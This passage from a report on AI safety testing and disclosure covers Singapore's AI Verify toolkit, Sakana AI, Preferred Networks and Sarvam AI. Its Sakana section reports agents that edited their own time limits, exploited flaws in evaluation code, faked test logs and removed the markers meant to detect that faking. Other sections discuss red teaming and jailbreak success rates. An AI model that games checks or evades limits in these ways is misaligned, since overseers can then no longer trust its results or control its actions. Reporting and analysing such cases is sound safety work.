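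For example, one safety outcome is regular testing for harms such as toxic answers. To achieve it, a company should run benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that suit the system and carry out red teaming before release. The company records the results as evidence, and the product manager, the risk team or other staff then decide whether the scores are acceptable.

A few checks cover the same dangers as frontier developers' frameworks. According to the AI Verify Foundation, companies should assess before deployment whether people could misuse a model to carry out cyberattacks or obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They should also have a plan to halt development or deployment if a system poses "unacceptable risk". Each company decides what is unacceptable, so it could tick "Yes" for a plan that names no condition for halting.

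The original technical tests are for what Singapore calls traditional AI, such as a model that decides whether to approve a loan. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) lists tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. Fairness tests compare a model's results for different groups of people. Explainability tests estimate how much each input contributed to a result, and robustness tests measure how well the model performs on altered inputs.

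The software can turn the results into a report tailored to the system. For generative AI, a separate tool records a company's answers to the process checks and produces a summary report. A "Yes" in this report is the company's own unverified claim unless an auditor has examined the evidence. The company also decides who sees the report. One check is whether the company publishes information about specific systems where the public interest warrants it, but a company can answer "No".

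### Who runs the foundation

IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 to develop testing tools with companies and outside programmers. It began with seven premier members, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future* (2023). By January 2026 it had more than 200 members, and its premier members included Amazon's cloud business AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the AI testing company Resaro. General members include Adobe and Advai, a British testing company, according to the foundation's *What our general members say*.

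The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, so a government agency controls it. But many members have a commercial interest in its work. Google and Microsoft sell AI systems that customers may test with its tools, while Resaro and Advai sell testing services and gain if more companies want them. These companies have useful expertise, but none is a neutral judge of how strict the tests should be or how much testing a company should buy.

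### Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit

Testing a chatbot is harder than testing a loan model because a chatbot can phrase a good or bad answer in many ways. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for benchmarking and red teaming language models and the applications built on them. The user connects a system and picks a test. Moonshot sends it the prompts, and a simple program or another language model scores the answers.

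The choice of evaluator can change the score. For the AILuminate safety benchmark, the foundation chose a version of Meta's Llama Guard as the evaluator because it missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives. Users can replace it with their own, so two companies' AILuminate scores may not be comparable unless both say which evaluator they used.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (version 1.0, January 2026) covers five risks and explains which tests to run and how to interpret the results. IMDA recommends testing the finished application's answers first, then examining its components to find the cause of any failures.

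| Risk | Tests of the application's answers | Components to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Compare answers with correct ones or with source documents; ask about topics outside the application's field | The search that retrieves documents for the model |
| Bias in decisions | Compare outcomes between groups; change one personal attribute and see whether the decision changes | Model, standing instructions, input filters |
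| Undesirable content | Measure which harmful content appears, how easily, and whether the application refuses harmless requests | Filters, standing instructions |
| Data leakage | Try to extract different types of sensitive data; check for needless refusals | Filters, standing instructions |
| Adversarial prompts | Attack the application directly, or hide instructions in a web page or document it reads | Filters, standing instructions |

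Examining the components can also reveal faults that don't show in a correct answer. An application might retrieve irrelevant documents and still answer one question correctly, then fail on the next.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the risk is higher. Language models can score the answers, but IMDA warns that the models can be inconsistent and may favour longer answers, so people should check a sample.

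Each company sets its own pass marks, which IMDA calls thresholds. It should set them before testing, to avoid adjusting them to suit the results. It may change a threshold afterwards if it has evidence for the change and documents it. IMDA recommends a "hard-gate" of zero failures for known examples of illegal content, such as terrorist material, and for high-stakes topics such as self-harm. In other cases, a company can compare its application with a human worker, a competing product, an earlier version or the base model.

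Comparing a derived model with its base model would be useful because a developer that ran the same tests before and after its own training could see whether that training had made the model less safe.

IMDA gives the example of Litmus, a service that tests Singapore government agencies' applications with 1,600 prompts. By default, an application passes if 95% of its answers are safe, so it could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. But the agency would have to investigate even one failure in the most serious categories, such as answers that could mislead citizens.

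IMDA's thresholds apply to the answers an application gives, while those in a capability-threshold framework such as OpenAI's apply to what a model can do. A chatbot could pass every content test because its filter blocks questions about weapons, even if the model behind the filter could answer them.

Agents need different tests because an agent can produce a correct result after opening a file it had no permission to read. In October 2026 IMDA released a separate starter kit for agents with a four-step process, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that the kit covers the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made.

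### Interpreting a failure rate

If a company sends its chatbot 200 test prompts and gets three harmful answers, the observed failure rate is 1.5%. Another 200 prompts of the same kind might produce one harmful answer or six, so the company should also report a range of plausible rates.

The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval. Its upper end is the failure rate *p* at which a test of 200 prompts would give three or fewer harmful answers only 2.5% of the time:

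Σ (from k = 0 to 3) C(200, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 200 prompts fail. The solution is about 4.3%. The lower end is the rate at which three or more harmful answers would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is about 0.3%. The test therefore fits a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 4.3%, and the highest of these is about fourteen times the lowest.

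Such a test is also very likely to miss rare failures. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to a disastrous answer, a test of 200 prompts has a 98% chance (0.9999²⁰⁰) of missing the failure. A chatbot that answered a million similar prompts a month would give about 100 such answers in that time.

A company would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in every 10,000 prompts on average. For a 99.99% chance, it would need about 92,000, since ln(0.0001)/ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,000. IMDA's figure of roughly 10,000 prompts for a 99.99% chance is too low, because that many prompts would give only about a 63% chance.

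The failure rate also doesn't measure severity. The three harmful answers might be rude remarks or instructions for making a poison. IMDA similarly notes that an application with 99% accuracy could still make critical errors in the remaining 1%, and it recommends reading the failures as well as counting them.

The interval is valid only if the 200 prompts are a random sample of the prompts the chatbot will receive. Prompts that engineers wrote in English don't represent what Malay speakers will ask, and they are even less representative of attacks, because an attacker tries many prompts and reuses the ones that work. The 1.5% rate could be accurate for ordinary customers while someone with a working attack gets a harmful answer nearly every time.

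IMDA advises companies to repeat their tests and calculate confidence intervals across the runs. This shows how much a system's answers vary, but running the same 200 prompts five times covers no new topics. Similarly, 200 variations on 20 questions provide less information than 200 unrelated prompts.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the foundation and IMDA tried out testing on real products between February and May 2025. They brought together 17 organisations with generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing companies. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside company had to test it.

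The applications included Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers, a service that checks suspected scams, a tool for screening job candidates, and a system that drafts emails to wealthy clients of the bank Standard Chartered. Twelve of the 17 were for an organisation's own staff and five were for outside users. In twelve cases, a person was involved in the workflow, which gave the organisation a chance to catch mistakes.

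Most organisations worried mainly about inaccurate answers, breaches of their industry's rules, and harmful content, though the details depended on the application. Standard Chartered wanted to know whether its emails broke the rules on investment advice. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for clients in Malaysia, worried about answers that might offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities there.

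Testers rarely used standard benchmarks except to check for harmful content, because no public set of questions could test whether a chatbot had answered correctly from a company's internal documents. They mostly wrote or generated their own test data, which was the hardest part. In 13 of the 17 cases, participants had difficulty finding or creating suitable data. Five reported problems with technical access or speed, five with confidentiality, privacy or security, and four with getting enough time from human experts.

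Most testers used only a few hundred prompts, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the exercises took a total of 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. A small company could spare that much time, but a few hundred prompts would usually be too few to detect the rare failures described above.

Changi General Hospital has an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for patients. Besides comparing the final text with a doctor's version, the testing company SoftServe checked each fact the model had extracted. It then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see whether they led to the right recommendation. A general score for summary quality might treat the number of polyps as one detail among many, even though an error in that number could make the whole summary useless.

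Advai tested CheckMate, the scam-checking service, with 300 prompts from one public benchmark, 100 from another and 386 that people had written for the test. IMDA concluded that the custom prompts were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate. In its summary of the case, IMDA did not report how many of the attacks succeeded.

IMDA and the foundation chose not to ask for the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, and the pilot produced practical advice that IMDA used in the Starter Kit. But without the results, the pilot is evidence of how companies test their applications, not of whether the 17 applications were safe.

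The pilot also excluded tests of the underlying model alone. A developer of language models would learn more from the AI Verify Foundation's 2023 catalogue of evaluations, which includes tests for extreme risks. The foundation's *Resource Library* describes the catalogue as a draft that recommends a minimum set of safety tests to run before releasing a model.

### The sandbox and accredited testers

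The pilot became a permanent programme on 7 July 2025, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. In the sandbox, the AI Verify Foundation introduces companies to testers, and the two sides agree on the terms. They have three months to complete the tests and write a case study, which the foundation publishes. The foundation's *Making AI assurance work in the real world* mentions tests of a recruitment application, a chatbot for the supermarket company FairPrice Group and AI agents for the property company CDL.

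The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says that test results stay confidential between the company and its tester unless they agree to share them. The case study covers the risks, methods and difficulties but not the results. Singapore's other regulators may observe, but a company can refuse to involve them. Neither IMDA nor any other regulator was expected to certify the applications.

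Other companies can learn how to test from the published cases, but the cases do not help customers choose between products, because an application that failed badly could have much the same case study as one that passed easily.

Outside testers solve part of the problem with self-testing, because a specialist is more likely than the system's builders to look for unexpected failures. But the company still chooses the tester and agrees on what to test. It may also pay the tester, who then has a reason to please the company.

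In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit testing companies, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that Singapore had introduced the scheme by October, alongside the kit for agents. The AI Verify Foundation has since announced the first group of accredited testers.

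Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The criteria in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, cover technical skill, track record, finances, capacity and a commitment to doing business in Singapore. They do not mention independence from clients. The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that the systems a tester checks are safe, and that a test does not cover later changes to a system. The scheme should help buyers avoid incompetent testers, but it does not require buyers to act on the test results.

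### Self-tests compared with self-reports

*Singapore AI Verify*, an OECD database entry about the toolkit's first version, makes the case for the toolkit by arguing that voluntary self-assessment is only a start and that companies should be able to show that their claims are verifiable.

Technical tests partly achieve this. A company can simply mention red teaming in a Hiroshima report, but a test produces a number that may surprise the company. If the company publishes the number along with the model version, the prompts and the evaluator, someone else can repeat the test. The process checks lack this advantage because they are more like the Hiroshima questionnaire than an experiment.

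A company that tests itself still has a lot of control over the outcome. It can test a well-protected chatbot and leave out the model it offers for download, and it can choose which results to publish. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 3% of prompts. In a test of 200 prompts, it has about a 15% chance of giving three or fewer harmful answers. If the company runs five such tests with different prompts, the chance that at least one looks this good is about 55%. If the company published only that test, the system would appear to give harmful answers at most half as often as it really does, even though the published figures were genuine.

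No pass mark in AI Verify or the Starter Kit is binding. Even the hard-gates are voluntary, so a company could find illegal content in its tests and release the application anyway without penalty under IMDA's guidelines, though other laws might apply. IMDA notes that regulators in some sectors may set their own minimum standards, which companies must meet whether or not they use its tools.

The foundation has also mapped AI Verify to two widely used frameworks: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. IMDA released a first mapping to the NIST framework in 2023 and another for generative AI in 2025. A mapping lists which AI Verify checks correspond to which parts of the other framework, so a company that operates in both Singapore and the United States can use the same documents for both.

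Mappings save companies work but do not make a company's answers more reliable. An ISO audit could make them more reliable, because an outsider would examine the evidence. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) announced a programme to support the standard in Singapore. But ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation's management system, so a well-managed company can still release a model that gives dangerous answers.

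Some evidence suggests that AI Verify is used outside Singapore. About half of the pilot's 33 organisations came from elsewhere, namely Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Many were testing companies looking for customers, so their participation does not show that developers in those places have adopted AI Verify. None of the 33 came from Japan, India or Russia. Developers in those three countries may still use the tools, since anyone can download AI Verify and Moonshot without telling the foundation.

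IMDA's own benchmarks could attract more users in Southeast Asia. In January 2026 it was still developing tests of factual knowledge and harmful content for the region, and Moonshot's ready-made benchmark for harmful content reflected a Western context. A red-teaming exercise that IMDA organised with partners from nine Asian countries in late 2024 found that cultural bias was common even in everyday use.

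## What Sakana AI and Preferred Networks publish about safety

A company's own documents can include details that questionnaires and toolkits leave out, such as who deals with a risk or what went wrong in an experiment. Preferred Networks has published an outline of who is responsible for AI risk inside the company. Sakana AI had no Hiroshima report at the end of November 2026, but it has published accounts of its own research systems misbehaving.

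### Who handles risk at Preferred Networks

Kenta Oono, who leads AI governance at Preferred Networks, described the company's system at a symposium on language model safety in July 2025. *Preferred NetworksのAIガバナンスへの取り組み* ("AI governance at Preferred Networks") (Oono, 2025) describes a risk and compliance committee, chaired by the chief executive, that reports to the board of directors. The committee gives instructions on AI risk to an AI governance team, which works with the business divisions and a separate risk assessment committee.

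A project team asks the risk assessment committee for a review, and the governance team assesses the risks specific to AI. The project team then receives instructions on how to reduce those risks. Internal auditors provide a further check.

The company's rules have four levels: a general AI policy, a governance policy, quality guidelines, and a development policy for each project. They draw on Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and on an industry consortium's guidelines for the quality of AI products. In the development policy, the project team records how it will handle each item in the quality guidelines and why. A team building a small internal tool can therefore skip checks that make sense only for a public chatbot. But Oono links only to the general AI policy, so outsiders cannot see which items a team left out or whether its reasons were good.

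This system gives staff a clear way to escalate a concern to the chief executive. Oono's outline of the process does not include a required approval before a release. The chief executive could presumably stop a launch at any time, as at most companies.

Preferred Networks (2024) has updated its company factbook to show that Daisuke Okanohara, who previously led research and business for the company's PLaMo models, became chief executive in November 2025. The factbook still lists the chief executive as head of the risk committee, so the committee's chair now knows the models very well but also has a strong interest in their success.

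### PLaMo and public funding

Preferred Networks trains PLaMo from scratch, so it cannot rely on safety training done by another developer. In its Hiroshima report that April, the company said it was still considering red teaming its language models, and its governance outline does not make clear whether it had begun.

In Preferred Networks' *PFN's PLaMo Translate to Be Adopted by Japan's Government AI Project "Gennai"* (2025), safety mostly means control over data. PLaMo Translate is small enough to run on a government agency's own computers, so the agency does not have to send confidential documents elsewhere. This helps protect against leaks but does not prevent serious mistranslations. The announcement mentions no tests for harmful or misleading output, though Preferred Networks may have given test results to the Digital Agency privately.

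The same announcement lists PLaMo-100B-Pretrained, which the company licenses only for non-commercial research. A pretrained model has learned to predict text but has not had the later training that usually teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The licence restricts how people may use the model but does not change how it answers.

The Japanese government has supported some of this work through GENIAC, a programme run by the economy ministry and the research funding agency NEDO. Preferred Networks won support in each of the first three rounds, and Sakana used results from GENIAC-funded research in a model it announced in November 2026. In their announcements, the companies describe GENIAC as a way to strengthen AI development in Japan, and neither mentions a safety test or safeguard as a condition of the funding. The funding agreements could include such a condition.

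### The AI Scientist

In August 2024, Sakana and its academic partners released The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas for machine-learning research, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts a paper about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes several runs that went wrong. In one, the system wrote code that kept launching new copies of itself until a person had to intervene. In another, it saved its progress at every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

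The researchers noticed these problems themselves and admitted that their software had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning it did little to isolate the system's code from the rest of the computer. They recommended running the system in an isolated container, with limits on storage and internet access. But Sakana released the code at the same time, so users who wanted this protection had to set it up themselves.

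Sakana AI presented some of these examples as "bloopers" in its announcement. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* also plays down the incident, arguing that saying the system removed its own limits is technically accurate but makes the incident sound more exciting than it was. That seems fair, since the system's job was to edit experiment code, and it may have treated a time limit like any other line in the file. But a limit offers little protection if the system can edit it, whatever the reason for the edit.

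Later accounts do not quite agree on the conditions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected AI behaviour, places the incident in a "controlled sandbox". Cong Lu and Jeff Clune worked on both this collection and The AI Scientist. Both descriptions could be accurate if the researchers ran poorly isolated software on an isolated machine, but readers cannot tell how much protection there was.

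### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's chips. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company claimed some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. An outside user known as main_horse then tested the kernels and found that the system had cheated.

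According to a copy of Sakana's statement on Scrapbox's community wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer*, the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases. Sakana apologised and tightened the evaluation. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

The company's researchers later measured how much such loopholes could distort results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of tests for AI-written kernels. The kernels were 3.13 times as fast as the standard versions on average, but only 1.49 times as fast after the researchers excluded flawed tasks. Some kernels that exploited loopholes had passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50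 to 120 times.

In response, Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that runs each kernel with varied starting values and inputs, so a kernel that works only for one test case should fail. They also used language models to screen out faulty kernels before testing the rest on a chip. The models correctly judged between 73% and 82% of the kernels in sets of 30, so the tests on the chip were still necessary.

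The correction was thorough, and it was possible because Sakana had published the kernels for anyone to test. But it came after the company had announced the false results. The incident is also harder to find now, because the original announcement page has become Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which only summarizes the revised paper. It mentions loopholes in existing benchmarks but not Sakana's mistaken claim or the person who found the problem.

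### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from May 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program, but not the language model inside it, and tests each new version. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that their agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that it had passed software tests it had not run. They asked the system to fix this problem in itself. They added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was probably imitating a tool instead of using one. One version of the agent stopped adding the markers, although the researchers had told it not to change them. The checker then had nothing to detect and gave that version a perfect score of 2.0.

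The best version that did not cheat scored 1.67, less than the version that cheated, so a company that chose by score alone would have released the one that cheated.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case of cheating by an AI agent, which the researchers found in their record of every change the system made to its code. They had hidden the checking program from the agent because cheating was more common when the agent could see it. The company concluded that this case was easy to detect but that preventing such cheating needed more work.

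Sakana took more precautions here than with The AI Scientist nine months earlier. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and limited internet access. They also promised that the public release would leave out any parts that gave the system extra access to a computer, and would include isolation by default. These are conditions on how to release a system, but they do not specify a result that would prevent its release.

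Zhang and colleagues suggested exploring a design in which one part of the system could halt the rest and the agent could not modify that part. This would be closer to a stopping rule, but someone would still have to decide what should trigger it.

### A rule that Sakana applied

Sakana AI has followed at least one stopping rule that it set in advance. With the organisers' permission, it submitted papers written entirely by a later version of The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It had decided to withdraw any that were accepted. One paper received an average score of 6.33 from human reviewers, above the average acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI withdrew it before publication. The company also obtained approval from an ethics board and watermarked its AI-written papers.

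Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who described the experiment in *Nature*, acknowledged that workshops have a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference. An accepted paper would still have been good publicity, but Sakana gave up the publication.

But the rule protected the scientific record and had nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. It also stopped only the paper, and Sakana released the code for the system that wrote it.

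### Products and policies in 2026

Sakana now sells products to businesses and the public. It launched its research agent, Sakana Marlin, in June 2026 and a mobile version of its chatbot on 2 December. Another product, Sakana Fugu Max, divides complex tasks among several AI models.

On 25 November Sakana AI (2026) announced Namazu Small, a language model with 30 billion parameters that it trained from an Nvidia base model. The company compared it with two Nvidia models on 25 benchmarks and published every score. Namazu Small did very well at searching the web but came last of the three on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions. It scored 40.6, compared with 47.5 for the Nvidia model of the same size.

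Several of the benchmarks are relevant to safety in a broad sense, since they measure whether answers are true or faithful to a source. None tests whether the model refuses dangerous requests or resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. Sakana may have run such tests without publishing them. Customers would find the results especially useful because Sakana plans to let them run Namazu Small on their own computers, where the company may be unable to see misuse.

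Sakana AI's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect in June, bans customers from using the company's services to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or produce material involving child sexual abuse. It also requires customers to involve qualified professionals in automated decisions in areas such as healthcare, credit and policing. The policy gives the company grounds to act against customers who break these rules, but does not commit it to testing how well a model would help someone who ignores them.

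The same policy bans tests, security evaluations and "other experimental activities" without the company's written approval. The clause appears among rules on cyberattacks and may be meant mainly to protect Sakana's computers. But it could also discourage the kind of independent testing that exposed problems with the AI CUDA Engineer. The clause matters most for products available only as a service.

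Military and intelligence uses also require written approval, and Sakana increasingly does such work itself. On 27 November 2026 it set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, to make defence and intelligence one of its core businesses. Sakana already works with Japan's defence ministry on combining AI systems to speed up reporting and resource allocation.

In its defence policy, Sakana AI rules out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, both for itself and for all current and future subsidiaries. It defines fully autonomous weapons as systems that choose and attack targets with no human involvement. The exclusion would therefore not cover a system that recommends targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer had only seconds to decide. Sakana promises technical and contractual measures to keep its products from using lethal force autonomously, but does not describe the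 measures.

For everything else, the company relies on Japanese law, including the constitutional limits on the use of force, and argues that it "does not need to reinvent the wheel". This is reasonable, because elected lawmakers have a better claim than a start-up to set defence policy. But the laws it cites, which govern when Japan's forces may fight and which equipment companies may export, do not specify how reliable an AI system must be before an analyst or commander uses it.

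### Is publishing failures enough?

Sakana's accounts of its failures are more informative than the general promises in many Hiroshima reports because they explain how a system cheated, why the check missed it and what the researchers changed. Preferred Networks reported no AI incidents in 2025, but it did not define "AI incident", so its report does not show that it is the safer company.

Other developers can also use these accounts to improve their own tests, since the problem is not unique to Sakana. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of attempts by AI agents to optimise code, including kernels, and checks their work on tasks the agents could not see. Reading about the AI CUDA Engineer would give a developer a concrete reason to use hidden tasks too.

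The main weakness of disclosure is that somebody has to notice the problem first. Before Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer's false results, it had already written about a system altering its own limits. Following its earlier advice on isolation would not have caught the error, because the flaw was in the evaluation itself. Problems may also be getting harder to notice. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, reports many cases this year that looked deliberate, and exploits that involve more steps.

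Disclosure also works best when mistakes are easy to reverse. Sakana could correct a false claim about speed within days. But it warned in its 2024 announcement that an AI scientist with access to a robotic biology laboratory could create a dangerous virus before anyone realised, and publishing an honest account afterwards would do little for the people the virus had harmed.

A threshold set in advance is only as reliable as the test behind it. A system that can alter the test can pass it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score showed. What Sakana learned from its failures would help it write better rules, so setting rules in advance and learning from failures work best together.

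Sakana AI particularly needs such rules because it now has a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. Its usage and defence policies cover what people do with its products and, unlike OpenAI's framework, do not address the risks of AI that speeds up AI research. Sakana could start with a narrow rule to stop any run in which an agent changes the code that limits or measures it, and to release that version only after a person has reviewed it. It could already enforce this rule using the change records it kept for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

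## What Indian developers have promised and published

India's model builders made their most prominent joint promise at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Four Indian developers, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments there. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, also lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere as signatories, but not Krutrim.

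### The New Delhi commitments

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and IT, announced two voluntary commitments on 19 February. One concerns how people use AI. Companies promised to publish statistics from anonymised and combined usage data, which should help governments study the effects of AI on jobs and skills. They can publish the data themselves or work through international collaborations, according to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*

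The other commitment is closer to safety. The signatories promised to evaluate AI systems in different languages and cultural contexts, and to develop flexible tools and benchmarks for under-represented languages and regions. A test in Bengali or Tamil can reveal dangerous answers that an English test would miss. But the stated aim is to make AI effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", so a company could plausibly keep this promise by measuring how well its model translates or answers exam questions.

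The commitments set no thresholds, so a company that found its model gave dangerous answers in Bengali could still release it without breaking them. In Seoul two years earlier, companies had promised to define intolerable risks and, in the extreme case, to withhold a model.

The deadline for the promise on usage data is the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group mentions no deadline for the language tests. It expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework, but the OECD does not verify those reports.

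Opinions of the result varied. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that having any commitments at all was a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but none of these reached the official outcome. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the language commitment as the first of its kind but warned that it could become a formality without more research and funding.

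The OECD's questionnaire has since gained a box on under-represented languages. Indian organisations are eligible to report, and Infosys has done so. None of the four Indian signatories was on the OECD's list at the end of November 2026, though they had not missed a deadline.

Developers also have few multilingual safety tests to choose from. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Counting each language in each dataset as one entry, it found only about 25 entries for safety or toxicity, nearly all in languages with plenty of digital text. For languages with little digital text, it described safety coverage as "effectively nonexistent". This suggests that a developer who wanted to test safety in Santali, for example, would probably have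 to write the test first. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft Research India, and Microsoft is a signatory, so their audit is a useful contribution to the language commitment.

### Sarvam AI

Sarvam AI has published more test results than any other Indian developer, though hardly any of them concern safety. It trained its 2026 models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, from scratch on computers provided by the government's IndiaAI Mission, and released the weights of both. The larger model uses 10.3 billion active parameters per token and was initially trained on 12 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this initial training took about 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the estimate for NTT's tsuzumi 2.

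Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* includes one paragraph on safety training. The company classified risks and wrote an internal specification of how the models should behave, taking ideas from the "constitutions" that some frontier developers have published. It then built prompts covering both common risks and risks specific to India. It used automated red teaming to produce harder prompts, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. Sarvam paired these with safe answers that followed its policy and trained the models on the pairs.

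This method is sensible, and the attention to Indian risks is a good reason to build a model in India. But Sarvam's specification is internal, so outsiders cannot check which requests the models should refuse, and the paragraph gives no example of an India-specific risk. Sarvam used red teaming to produce training material but did not report how often the attacks succeeded before or after that training.

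That second number matters more because Sarvam later trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. The prompts covered mathematics, coding, science, web search and the use of software tools. The rewards depended on correct results, following instructions, formatting and overall quality. "Overall quality" might include safety, but Sarvam does not mention a reward for refusing dangerous requests or a check that the earlier safety training still worked.

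The main results table for Sarvam 105B covers 14 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and work as an agent. None of them measures bias, refusals or resistance to attack. The model scored 45% on a version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. A model that can repair software may also be of some use to an attacker, but Sarvam reports no cybersecurity test score.

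Sarvam also built its own test for Indian languages. It wrote 110 prompts in English, translated them into 22 languages, and presented each one in both the native script and the Latin letters that people often use in messages. Google's Gemini 3 compared Sarvam 105B's answers with those of other models and rated Sarvam's better about 90% of the time. This is the kind of evaluation that signatories promised in New Delhi. However, Gemini judged the answers on fluency, correct language and script, usefulness, and length, and an unsafe answer could do well on all four.

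Sarvam's figures also contain a small discrepancy. In the text, Sarvam 30B scores 88.3 on AIME 25, a mathematics test, but in the table it scores 80.0. Sarvam 105B scored 88.3, so somebody probably copied the wrong number. The mistake is harmless, but readers could catch it only because Sarvam published both figures, and they have no safety figures to check in the same way.

Such figures would naturally go in a model card. Sarvam AI's card *Sarvam-105B* has headings for the model's architecture, its benchmarks and how to run it, but none for safety or limitations. People who download the weights need this information most, because they use the model without any filters Sarvam may have in its assistant, Indus.

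Sarvam has since replaced the smaller model, and its *Sarvam-30B (Deprecated)* page directs users to the 105B model. In November 2026, *Sarvam Models by Sarvam.ai*, in the directory LLM Reference, listed another model, Sarvam Prism. Sarvam's account of its safety training covers only the 30B and 105B models, so it does not show how the company trained Prism.

### Independent tests of Sarvam's models

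Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, examined both models in April. It found that they often gave false answers relative to their knowledge and tried to answer far more questions than they declined. For a student or a patient, a model that guesses when it should decline to answer may be a more immediate danger than one with some knowledge of weapons. The finding also shows why capability scores are not enough on their own. Sarvam 105B scored 90.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but MMLU does not measure whether a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge.

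Researchers have tested refusals mainly on an older model, Sarvam-M, which Sarvam built from a French base model. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) sent Sarvam-M 7,200 adversarial prompts in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi and used another AI model to grade the answers. Sarvam-M gave harmful answers about 70% of the time and clearly refused only 18.9% of the prompts. Google's small Gemma 3 model did slightly worse, at about 74%, so the weakness was not unique to Sarvam.

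*Inspect India Evals* (2026) reported a much better result for Sarvam-M, which scored 100% on the safety items, but it used only five samples per benchmark. Even with five safe answers out of five, the 95% confidence interval for a model's failure rate runs from zero to about 52%. Mondal and colleagues' prompts were also designed to get past a model's refusals, and a model can easily answer a few ordinary questions safely yet fail on thousands of prompts like these.

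Neither study tested Sarvam 30B or 105B. Sarvam trained those models from scratch and gave them new safety training, so they could be much safer than Sarvam-M or have different weaknesses. Sarvam could resolve much of this uncertainty by running the same prompts on the 105B model and publishing the results.

### Krutrim and BharatGen

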